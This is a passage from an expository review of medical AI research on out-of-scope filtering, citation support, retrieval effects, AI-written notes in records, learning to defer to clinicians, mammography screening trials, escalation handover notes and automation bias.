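The training data included easy out-of-scope questions from general and medical question sets, and hard ones that a language model had made by swapping terms, such as "prostate" for "uterus". On the hard questions, the energy filter had an AUROC of 0.961, against about 0.95 for an ordinary classifier. A method based on distance to the nearest known questions had an AUROC of 0.855 on the hard questions and 0.998 on the easy ones. With a threshold that accepted 95% of in-scope questions, the energy filter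 let through 23.5% of the hard out-of-scope questions and the classifier let through 33.1%.

That is an improvement, but nearly one in four hard questions still got past the filter. The hard test questions came from the same word-swapping procedure as the training questions, so the network may partly have learned to recognise the swaps. Shankar and colleagues did not test the filter in a clinic or connect it to a complete answering system.

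The energy score depends only on the question. In a service for anticoagulants, the apixaban request would have low energy whether or not the record contained a recent kidney test. A developer would therefore also need to test whether the retrieved evidence is sufficient to answer the question.

### Whether citations support claims

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. A working link shows only that the source exists.

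SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tests whether web sources support the medical answers that cite them. According to a summary in *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), at least half of a model's responses lacked full support, as judged by a language model. Models that used retrieval also had this problem.

In a stricter task, Zhang and colleagues required models to attach a short, exact quotation to every claim. Fourteen models answered 222 questions using sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. A program checked that each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for small formatting differences. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether each claim's quotations alone supported every point in it. The last column of the table also counts claims for which the judge found the missing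 evidence elsewhere in the sections the model had read.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by quotations | Claims supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

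A genuine quotation often supports only part of a claim. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation supported the drug, dose and purpose, but not the starting week. Of the model's 401 claims that were not fully supported by their quotations, 347 added an unsupported detail like this one. Another 40 stated a recommendation more strongly than the source did, 9 extended a recommendation to more patients, and 5 presented an association as a cause.

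The Claude models wrote more long sentences, which are harder to support fully, but GPT-5.4 did better at every sentence length. The large gains in the last column suggest that the models usually had the evidence but quoted too little of it. A clinician with only the quotation would have to find the rest. Asking explicitly for quotations that cover every point helped most models, but a gap remained.

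Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. But the test conditions were favourable, because a model had written the questions from the guidelines, so the relevant evidence existed. A fully supported claim can still be wrong for a particular patient. The apixaban dose, for example, passed its check even though it was stated without its conditions.

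### When retrieval makes answers worse

Kim and colleagues found that retrieval can make medical answers worse. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows assessed GPT-4o's and Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 200 questions, with and without retrieval. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages contained information needed for an adequate answer, and for 31% of questions none did. With retrieval, the share of answers free of factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama.

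Both models also left out essential facts that they had included without retrieval, especially when the passages did not mention those facts. Irrelevant passages caused other problems. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used this dose to measure how the body processes the drug but did not address which dose is safest.

Retrieval also lowered the accuracy of more capable models. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on five medical question sets and by 5.0 points on published clinical cases. Kim and colleagues suggest that a strong model has already learned most of what is in a standard collection, so the retrieved passages add little and irrelevant ones can lead it to wrong answers.

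They then tried to repair retrieval by searching with the model's draft reasoning instead of the original question, and by removing irrelevant passages with a filter trained on the experts' labels. With both changes, the system beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models tested. On the question sets, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.6 points higher than without retrieval, but GPT-5.4 still scored 1.0 point lower. Searching with a draft can also reinforce its mistakes. In one child's case, the draft favoured parvovirus, so the search missed the evidence for ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis.

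Kim and colleagues also offer the best argument for retrieval. Exam questions and published cases mostly test established knowledge, while new guidelines, hospital protocols and a patient's own records may not be in a model's training data. This argument seems decisive for patient records, because a renewal service has to look up a patient's creatinine value. For general knowledge, developers should compare each system with the same model without retrieval, and repeat the comparison whenever they change the model or the document collection.

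The quality of the retrieval system may matter too. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence, a search-based tool for clinicians, with those from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 620 questions came from physicians who used OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence's win rate on accuracy was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate.

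All three rivals could search the web, so this result doesn't show that retrieval is better than no retrieval. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. Feng and colleagues acknowledge an earlier study in which general models did better than specialised tools. That study used 12 graders and questions from a hospital's ChatGPT service. Both results may be right for the questions each tool usually receives.

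### AI-written notes in patient records

A further problem with retrieval from patient records is that AI tools now write some of the notes that later models read. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested the effects by inserting AI-written summaries of earlier notes into records from 300 hospital admissions, then having other models summarise each stay.

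Adding AI-written summaries to the record made later AI summaries slightly but consistently worse. When AI text made up half of the record, another model rated the accuracy of the main model's summaries 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when the added text was copied from human notes. This effect was about half as large as the ordinary variation between repeated runs. The harm came from the content of the added summaries, not just their length or AI wording, since copied notes and standard filler text of the same length did little harm, and having AI reword the copied notes had no clear effect.

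In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues added an unsupported diagnosis to a note as a possibility. The main model repeated it in 24.6% of its summaries when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. These rates varied widely between models. The rate for related diagnoses fell by more than half when a different model wrote the insertions. When models repeated the diagnosis, they almost always presented it as possible rather than confirmed. Standard quality scores did not detect the change.

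A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged only 14 of the inserted diagnoses unsupported. Seven of those 14 reappeared, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The records predate language models and the AI text was artificial, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in hospitals today.

Checking claims against a record can miss errors already in the record. If an earlier model wrote an unsupported diagnosis into a note, a verifier such as VeriFact could find that note and label the diagnosis as supported. For laboratory values, a system can avoid this by reading the original dated result instead of a summary. A suspected diagnosis often has no such original entry, so each note would need a label showing whether AI had drafted it. The system could then decide that a diagnosis lacks sufficient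 evidence if it appears only in unreviewed AI text.

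## Choosing between answering, asking and handing over

Low confidence is a poor reason to hand a case over if the clinician is no more likely to get it right. Many cases that are hard for a model are hard for people too. Before deferring, a system should therefore compare its own expected loss with the clinician's. It should also consider whether asking the patient for one more fact would help more than answering or handing the case over immediately.

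### Comparing the model with the clinician

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced this comparison under the name "learning to defer". They imagine a model that detects melanoma but is often wrong about the amelanotic form, which lacks the usual dark pigment. With a confidence threshold, the model would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer.

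A system that follows this reasoning defers when:

clinician's expected loss + cost of review < model's expected loss

The table applies the rule to two made-up cases, with a loss of 1 for an error and a review cost of 0.02.

| Case | Model's expected loss | Clinician's expected loss | Clinician's loss plus review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale lesion | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.47 | Model answers |
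| Dark mole that has changed shape | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Clinician decides |

The clinician does better on the mole because the patient can describe how it has changed, which a single photograph doesn't show. An 80% confidence threshold would be wrong in both cases, because the model would defer the pale lesion to the clinician, where its confidence is 62%, and keep the mole, where its confidence is 90%.

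The clinician's accuracy matters even more when some errors are much worse than others. In the earlier screening example for Chow's rule, a patient with a 3% probability of disease went to a clinician because review had an expected loss of 1, compared with 1.94 for flagging the patient. That calculation assumed a perfect clinician. If the clinician misses 20% of sick patients and each miss adds a loss of 200, the expected loss from deferring rises to 2.2 (1 + 0.03 × 0.2 × 200), and flagging becomes the better choice.

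Many systems still ignore who will receive the case. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, describe one that reads medical reports and defers those whose predicted probability of disease is closest to 50%. This works well if the people receiving the cases are equally good at all of them.

The rule picks the better of two options even when both are bad. If the system has a 62% chance of being right about a possible melanoma and the doctor has a 55% chance, the rule selects the system's answer, but neither is reliable enough and the patient probably needs a biopsy.

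### Learning the rule from past cases

A developer doesn't know in advance how likely a clinician is to be wrong about a new patient, so the system has to learn this from past cases. For each case, the developer needs the model's input, the correct label and the clinician's decision. The model of Madras and colleagues outputs a prediction and a probability of passing the case to the clinician. The training loss combines the model's loss on cases it keeps with the clinician's loss on cases it passes on. When the clinician has information the model lacks, the model can still learn which kinds of case benefit from it.

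Madras and colleagues proved that if the clinician's loss is the same for every case, their method reduces to ordinary abstention with a fixed penalty, as in Chow's rule. They also pointed out that deferral can affect fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against one group, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain.

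Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a simpler way to train such a system. They treat "defer" as an extra label, so a classifier with two diagnoses gets three outputs, and the system takes whichever is largest. The loss for each training case is:

loss = −log p(correct label) − m × log p(defer)

Here m is 1 if the clinician was right and 0 otherwise. Every case pushes up the output for the correct label, and cases that the clinician got right also push up the output for deferring. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a model that minimises this loss makes the same choices as the best possible rule, which defers whenever the clinician is at least as likely to be right as the model. (This version leaves out the cost of review, which they show how to add.)

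Suppose that among images like a new patient's, 70% show melanoma and 30% show a harmless mole, and that the clinician diagnoses 80% of them correctly. A perfectly trained model would output these three numbers divided by their sum, 1.8, which gives 0.39 for melanoma, 0.17 for a mole and 0.44 for deferring, so the system would defer. If the clinician diagnosed only 60% correctly, the outputs would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the system would answer "melanoma".

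Training the classifier together with the deferral rule can work better than training the classifier first, estimating the clinician's accuracy separately and comparing the two. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of patients, in which the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier is too simple to fit both. If the classifier learns from everyone, it does badly on both groups. Joint training lets it specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. This advantage should shrink as models become flexible enough to fit both groups. Specialising also makes the system dependent on the expert, since the model never learns to handle the larger group.

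### When clinicians' time is short

A fixed penalty for review does not account for the other patients waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue to the problem. In its main experiments, one case arrives per round, and the penalties are 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The expert finishes a case in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight. The system should defer only if the expected penalty for an error exceeds the penalty for the review plus that for all the extra waiting the deferral causes.

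If the model has a 60% chance of getting the last case of a session right, answering has an expected loss of 0.40. When the queue is empty, deferring has an expected loss of 0.31, including about 0.06 for waiting, so the system should defer. If four cases are already waiting, the new one would wait about 13 penalized rounds. This raises the expected loss from deferring to about 0.65, so the system should answer. The threshold for deferring is stricter earlier in the session, because each deferral can also delay cases that arrive later.

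The accuracy of the system in this study is unknown at the start, and only expert review shows whether an answer was right. If the system happens to be right in the first few reviewed cases, it could overestimate its accuracy and stop deferring, and it would then get no reviews to correct the estimate. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy and defers more until it has enough reviews.

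The algorithm was tested on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, using agreement among 20 answers as the confidence signal. Even when all 20 answers from the open model Qwen3-4B agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. A method that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the algorithm.

The study assumes that experts are always right and that every case can wait equally well, neither of which is true in a clinic. The rule also makes a system answer more cases itself when staff are busy, even though a wrong answer is just as risky for the patient. That follows from the costs, but a hospital should probably set an error limit that applies however long the queue is, and treat a growing queue as a reason to add staff. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in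 on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a safeguard like this. When the system can no longer show with 95% confidence that the diagnoses it accepts meet a minimum standard, it sends every case to a clinician.

### Clinicians whose accuracy changes

Clinicians also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists at mammography workshops, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system considers the time and the expert's accuracy on recent deferred cases. It defers more cases when the expert is doing well and fewer when the expert's accuracy drops.

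In a test on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week, the average AUROC of the model and radiologist together rose from 0.792 to 0.837. Mou and colleagues exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain with a real radiologist would probably be smaller. When they replayed real people's answers on everyday photographs, accuracy improved for three annotators by 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points.

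Each deferral can also make the next one less reliable. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls with every case handled. The system keeps the share of cases it sends to the expert within a set range, and learns to send those where the expert's attention helps most. With a range of 55% to 65%, for example, it handles about 40% of cases itself. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the available experts change from one round to the next.

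Mou and colleagues acknowledge a side effect of these methods. When the system estimates that a clinician is tiring, it takes over more cases, which reduces human oversight. It also gets less feedback and may not detect when the clinician has recovered. Occasionally deferring a case to check for recovery would help with the second problem.

### Asking as a third action

So far the system could either answer or hand the case to a clinician, but the patient with the pale lesion needed a test more than a second opinion. Asking a question or ordering a test is worthwhile if the result could change what the system does next and the expected improvement outweighs the drawbacks of waiting.

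Suppose a service is deciding whether to renew apixaban for a patient whose kidney test is up to date. It estimates a 20% chance that the patient takes painkillers bought without a prescription. Let a clinician review count as a loss of 1, and let renewing have an expected loss of 10 if the patient takes them and 0.2 if not. Renewing without asking then has an expected loss of 2.16, compared with 1 for handing over. If asking a question adds a loss of 0.1, the service can ask, then hand over if the patient says yes and renew if the patient says no. This has an expected loss of 0.46.

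This calculation assumes that the system uses the answer well. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested whether language models do. They took 50 synthetic patients from DDXPlus, a diagnostic dataset, and created four versions of each, with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence revealed, which gave 200 evidence states. Three models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. The prompt left out how much evidence was hidden. If a model asked, it chose a question from a list, received the answer from the patient's file, and then had to diagnose or defer.

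| Model | Diagnosed at once | Asked | Deferred | Asked when nothing was left to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 2% |

At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. A hospital that switched models could therefore see a large change in how many cases reach its clinicians, even with the same patients. Yang and Wu turned off GPT's reasoning and left the other models on their default settings, which may explain some of the difference.

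Qwen's questions about complete files are understandable, since it had no way to detect that the files were complete, and in a real clinic there is always another question to ask. But a system that still requests more information in half of such cases needs an external limit on the number of questions and a rule for what happens when it reaches that limit.

Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen chose useful questions. In the 105 states where it asked and something was left to reveal, they compared the fact it chose with one picked at random from the same list. Qwen then gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after its own question and 57.1% after a random one. It gave a correct diagnosis in 43.8% of all 105 states after its own question and 38.1% after a random one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the diagnoses it gave, 64.8% were correct after its own question and 66.7%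 after a random one. Choosing its own question may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis, but it did not reliably make it more accurate.

Adding the third action did not clearly improve safety either. Compared with when Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, correct diagnoses fell from 105 to 78, while wrong ones fell only from 32 to 30. With complete evidence, wrong diagnoses fell from 9 to 2 out of 50, but in half of those cases Qwen had asked a question that no one could answer. Yang and Wu had no reference labels for the best action in each state, so they could not count how many deferrals were justified.

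An earlier benchmark, MediQ (Li and colleagues, 2024), revealed a similar problem. It gives a model an incomplete patient history and lets it request more information. According to Yang and Wu's summary of the results, simply prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. The graph-based system KnowGuard, described earlier, got better results by searching guidelines after each reply, which suggests that models need help choosing questions and deciding when to stop.

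The "humble AI" framework from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combines asking and deferring. Shryock reports that developers can add its modules to an existing system. One module computes an Epistemic Virtue Score to check whether the system's confidence matches the available evidence. If confidence is too high, the system pauses and requests specific tests or recommends a specialist. The team is adding the framework to systems based on the MIMIC hospital records and introducing it to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health, but has not reported results for patients. The experiment with Qwen is a reason for caution, because Qwen had similar options and used them poorly.

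### The three actions in the apixaban case

The 74-year-old woman's request differs from the renewal above because her kidney test is overdue. The service should first search her record for a newer result and ask whether she has had a blood test elsewhere. If there is no newer result, the service should hand the request to a clinician, because her answers can't replace the test. The clinician can order one and decide whether to renew in the meantime.

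Some questions are still worth asking before the handover. The service should first ask about black stools and unusual bruising, because either would make the case urgent, and hand over at once if she reports one. It should also ask how many tablets she has left, which determines how quickly the clinician has to act. Knowing her weight and how much ibuprofen she takes would save the clinician time, but the service shouldn't delay the handover if she doesn't know or doesn't reply.

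The service can also answer part of the request without a clinician. It can tell her not to stop apixaban without medical advice, because that warning is on the drug's label and doesn't depend on her test result. A single request can therefore call for all three actions, whereas Yang and Wu's benchmark made models choose one at a time.

### Deferral tests on medical images

Most evidence on learned deferral comes from stored images. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, trained 50 neural networks for each of several diagnoses. They passed the networks' predictions and two measures of uncertainty to another network, which either made the diagnosis or deferred. They compared this with Mozannar and Sontag's method without the uncertainty measures.

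| Task | F1 score of both methods | Deferred by the earlier method | Deferred with uncertainty measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.96 | 69% | 36% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.84 | 75% | 51% |
| Heart attack | 0.88 | 55% | 38% |
| Any other chronic illness | 0.82 | 54% | 49% |

The new method nearly halved the number of referrals for pleural effusion at equal F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity. A simple rule that refers a case when the 50 networks disagree would have referred none of the X-rays, because the networks agreed on the label of every image.

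However, methods with the same F1 score can differ in safety. For a collapsed lung, the earlier method had a reported sensitivity of 42% and the new one 85%. An F1 of 0.84 is impossible at a sensitivity of 42% if both numbers describe patients with the disease, so at least one of them must have been calculated differently. The study involved no clinicians, gave every deferral the same penalty, and counted every deferred patient as correctly diagnosed in its overall scores. It is good evidence for a better abstention rule, but it did not test the choice between a model and a particular clinician.

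CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, comes closer to that choice. It uses a model's confidence scores to combine the strengths of the model and the radiologist, according to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, which describes a similar system for staging liver scarring on CT scans. In that study, the radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early scarring. Differences like these make learned deferral worthwhile. Combining the two reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

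Choosing between an AI and an unaided clinician does not always improve accuracy. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI 92.3%. A system that learned to choose between the AI and an unaided radiologist reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. When it could also defer to a radiologist who had seen the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred.

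The gain is large for such a small dataset. A version given only the target disease, without the image or the AI's output, also reached 97.5%. The system therefore seems to have learned which reader is best for each disease, not which images are difficult. Sun and colleagues also pooled the radiologists into one average reader, so a hospital would still have to check whether the same assignments suit its own staff.

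### Which mammograms get a second reader

Breast screening provides evidence from real programmes. In standard double reading, two radiologists examine each mammogram, and the programme recalls a woman for more tests if they find something suspicious. AI can change this process by removing a reader, adding one or raising an alert, and each change needs its own evaluation.

The German PRAIM study kept both readers. It covered 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites, 260,739 of them screened with AI support. The software marked mammograms as normal when it rated them clearly unsuspicious, but radiologists still read them. It raised an alert when a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious. The alert addressed possible human errors, whereas most systems in this field try to catch the model's errors.

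According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the mammograms they read with it may have differed from the others. The study, known as PRAIM, is strong evidence that AI-supported double reading can work in ordinary practice, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference the AI caused or whether a programme could safely drop a reader.

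The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported or standard reading. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists also had the software's findings as decision support. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms had a single reader. At that rate, ten mammograms would need about 11 readings, instead of 20 if each had two readers. That is a 45% reduction, close to the 44.2% that the trial measured.

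*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that the trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups. Finding more cancers at screening does not prove a benefit, because some might never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screen and the next scheduled one.

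In the trial's 2026 results, reported in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the interval-cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not worse than standard reading by more than a set margin. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Programmes can therefore conclude that saving readings this way did not lead to more missed cancers, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

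Because MASAI assigned women at random, the AI-supported process as a whole probably caused the difference in detection. But the trial can't separate the effect of allocating readers from the effect of showing radiologists the software's findings. It also didn't test learning to defer in the strict sense, because the score measured the risk of cancer rather than whether a second radiologist would do better than the first, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

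The effect of using a score of 10 as the cut-off depends on the software version. In the retrospective comparison, the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, so about one in eight of these cancers would have had a single reader. A newer version gave that score to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers.

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study gave the AI a different role, as an independent third reader. A mammogram above a set risk score went to a panel discussion even if both radiologists had passed it. The study also found that replacing one of the two radiologists with AI did not reduce detection by more than the permitted margin. The systematic review calculates a pooled result for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study but advises against using it, because the three studies addressed different questions. That seems right,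 since results from adding AI as an extra reader are of little use to a hospital that wants to remove a radiologist.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows why local testing matters too. In a simulation on 115,973 stored mammograms from the British health service, replacing the second reader with Google's software cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the software at 12 working sites without letting it influence care, and had to recalibrate its threshold because the new mammograms differed from the stored ones.

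## Escalation and the clinician's response

In the mammography trials, a radiologist was already there to read every image, but a patient who writes to a renewal service has no clinician waiting. Deferring her case helps only if a particular person receives it in time, understands it and acts on it.

### The parts of an escalation

A complete escalation has a trigger, an urgency level, a named recipient, a time limit, a handover note and a fallback. Suppose the 74-year-old woman who wants her apixaban renewed writes at 9 a.m. on Monday. She has taken her morning dose and has six tablets left.

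| Part | What it settles | In the apixaban case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Why the system stops | Overdue kidney test and new ibuprofen use |
| Urgency | How soon delay could cause harm | Last tablet on Thursday morning |
| Named recipient | Who has to decide | Dr Lee, the prescriber on duty |
| Time limit | When the recipient must reply | Tuesday noon |
| Handover note | What the recipient needs to know | See the note below |
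| Fallback | What happens if nobody replies | The on-call clinician at Tuesday noon, then a phone call to the patient on Wednesday |

The time limit is set by counting back from when the patient will run out of tablets. At two a day, she takes the last one on Thursday morning, and her next dose is due that evening. If the blood test takes a day and the pharmacy another, a clinician has to see the request by Tuesday. She would run out under a standard limit of three working days, though that limit might suit most renewals.

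If the first clinician doesn't reply, the system has to escalate to another person, because refusing by default would leave the patient without an anticoagulant. If that person doesn't reply either, someone has to phone the patient and tell her where to get a short-term supply.

The trigger shouldn't depend only on the model's confidence. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots rated the urgency of psychiatric cases and their own confidence. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 in which they underrated an emergency. A low-confidence trigger would have caught none of those 23. Fixed checks, such as the date rule and the list of questions described earlier, don't rely on confidence.

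### The handover note

For *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten outpatient physicians about what they would need in order to review an AI system's work. The physicians preferred the SOAP note, a standard format with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnosis (assessment) and the next steps (plan). They also wanted the original conversation so they could check the note against it.

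The note below uses the first two parts and puts the decision and the deadline at the top. The patient's answers and the test value are made up.

> **To:** Dr Lee. A reply is needed by Tuesday 12:00, after which this request passes to the on-call clinician.\
> **Decision needed:** whether to renew apixaban 5 mg twice a day, and whether to do so before a new kidney test.\
> **Why the system stopped:** the last creatinine result is fourteen months old, and the patient has started ibuprofen.\
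> **Patient reports (Monday 09:10):** she has taken ibuprofen 400 mg, bought at a supermarket, on most days for three weeks for knee pain. She has had no black stools or unusual bruising, and no blood test elsewhere. She weighs about 70 kg. She has six apixaban tablets left, the last due on Thursday morning.\
> **Record:** she is 74 and has atrial fibrillation. Her last creatinine result was 1.1 mg/dL.\
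> **Not known:** her current kidney function, and whether she could manage without ibuprofen.\
> **Told to the patient:** keep taking apixaban, expect a reply by Tuesday noon, and get emergency care for black stools or heavy bleeding.\
> AI drafted this note. The full conversation and laboratory result are attached.

The note separates what she said from what the record contains, because the two can be wrong in different ways. It lists the missing facts, so Dr Lee doesn't have to work out whether the system looked for them. It also gives the advice she has already received, so Dr Lee can correct it if necessary. It omits the assessment and plan, where the model's tentative answer would go.

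### When clinicians see the model's answer

A tentative answer could save Dr Lee time, and it might be right. In the earlier risk-coverage example, the model was right on 312 of the 400 cases it deferred. The argument against including a tentative answer is automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

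Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

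Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases with flawed recommendations, the unadjusted loss on those cases was about 23 points. No group in the trial worked without GPT-4o, so the loss compared with having no advice could be smaller.

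A warning signal might help. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, again with errors in three. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and a numerical rating supplied by three models from different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which signal helped, but it suggests that a handover note with a tentative answer should include an independent check of that answer.

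Results from ordinary care are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which a classifier could barely distinguish specialists' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatments. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. That seems too strong, because if the chatbot was usually right, doctors could have copied its few mistakes without changing the overall pattern of their notes.

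### When clinicians know the answer is missing

Withholding the AI's answer itself affects the clinician's decision. Many simulations of deferral assume that clinicians decide these cases as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

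Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease) were each contributing, and chose treatments. The first three cases had no AI predictions. In the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI score for every condition. For the other 134 clinicians, the researchers replaced the predictions likely to do harm with a message that the model "defers to you". They picked these predictions using the known diagnoses, so about nine in ten of them were wrong. A system in clinical use, without those diagnoses, would be much less accurate at choosing when to abstain.

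The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was likely to do harm.

| Outcome | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses, among conditions present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among those needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments, among those not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |

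(These figures come from a revised version of the paper. An earlier version gave diagnostic accuracy as 66%, 56% and 64%.)

Withholding the predictions almost restored diagnostic accuracy and prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but it did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians missed 31 of every 100 needed treatments without AI and 42 when the model deferred. Missed diagnoses also rose, although the increase was not statistically significant.

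Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent. If so, a plain explanation is not enough to prevent this misreading, because every clinician in that group had to confirm beforehand that a deferral expressed no opinion. Another possibility is that the scores still on display drew their attention. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and a deferral on pneumonia might treat the heart failure and forget the antibiotics.

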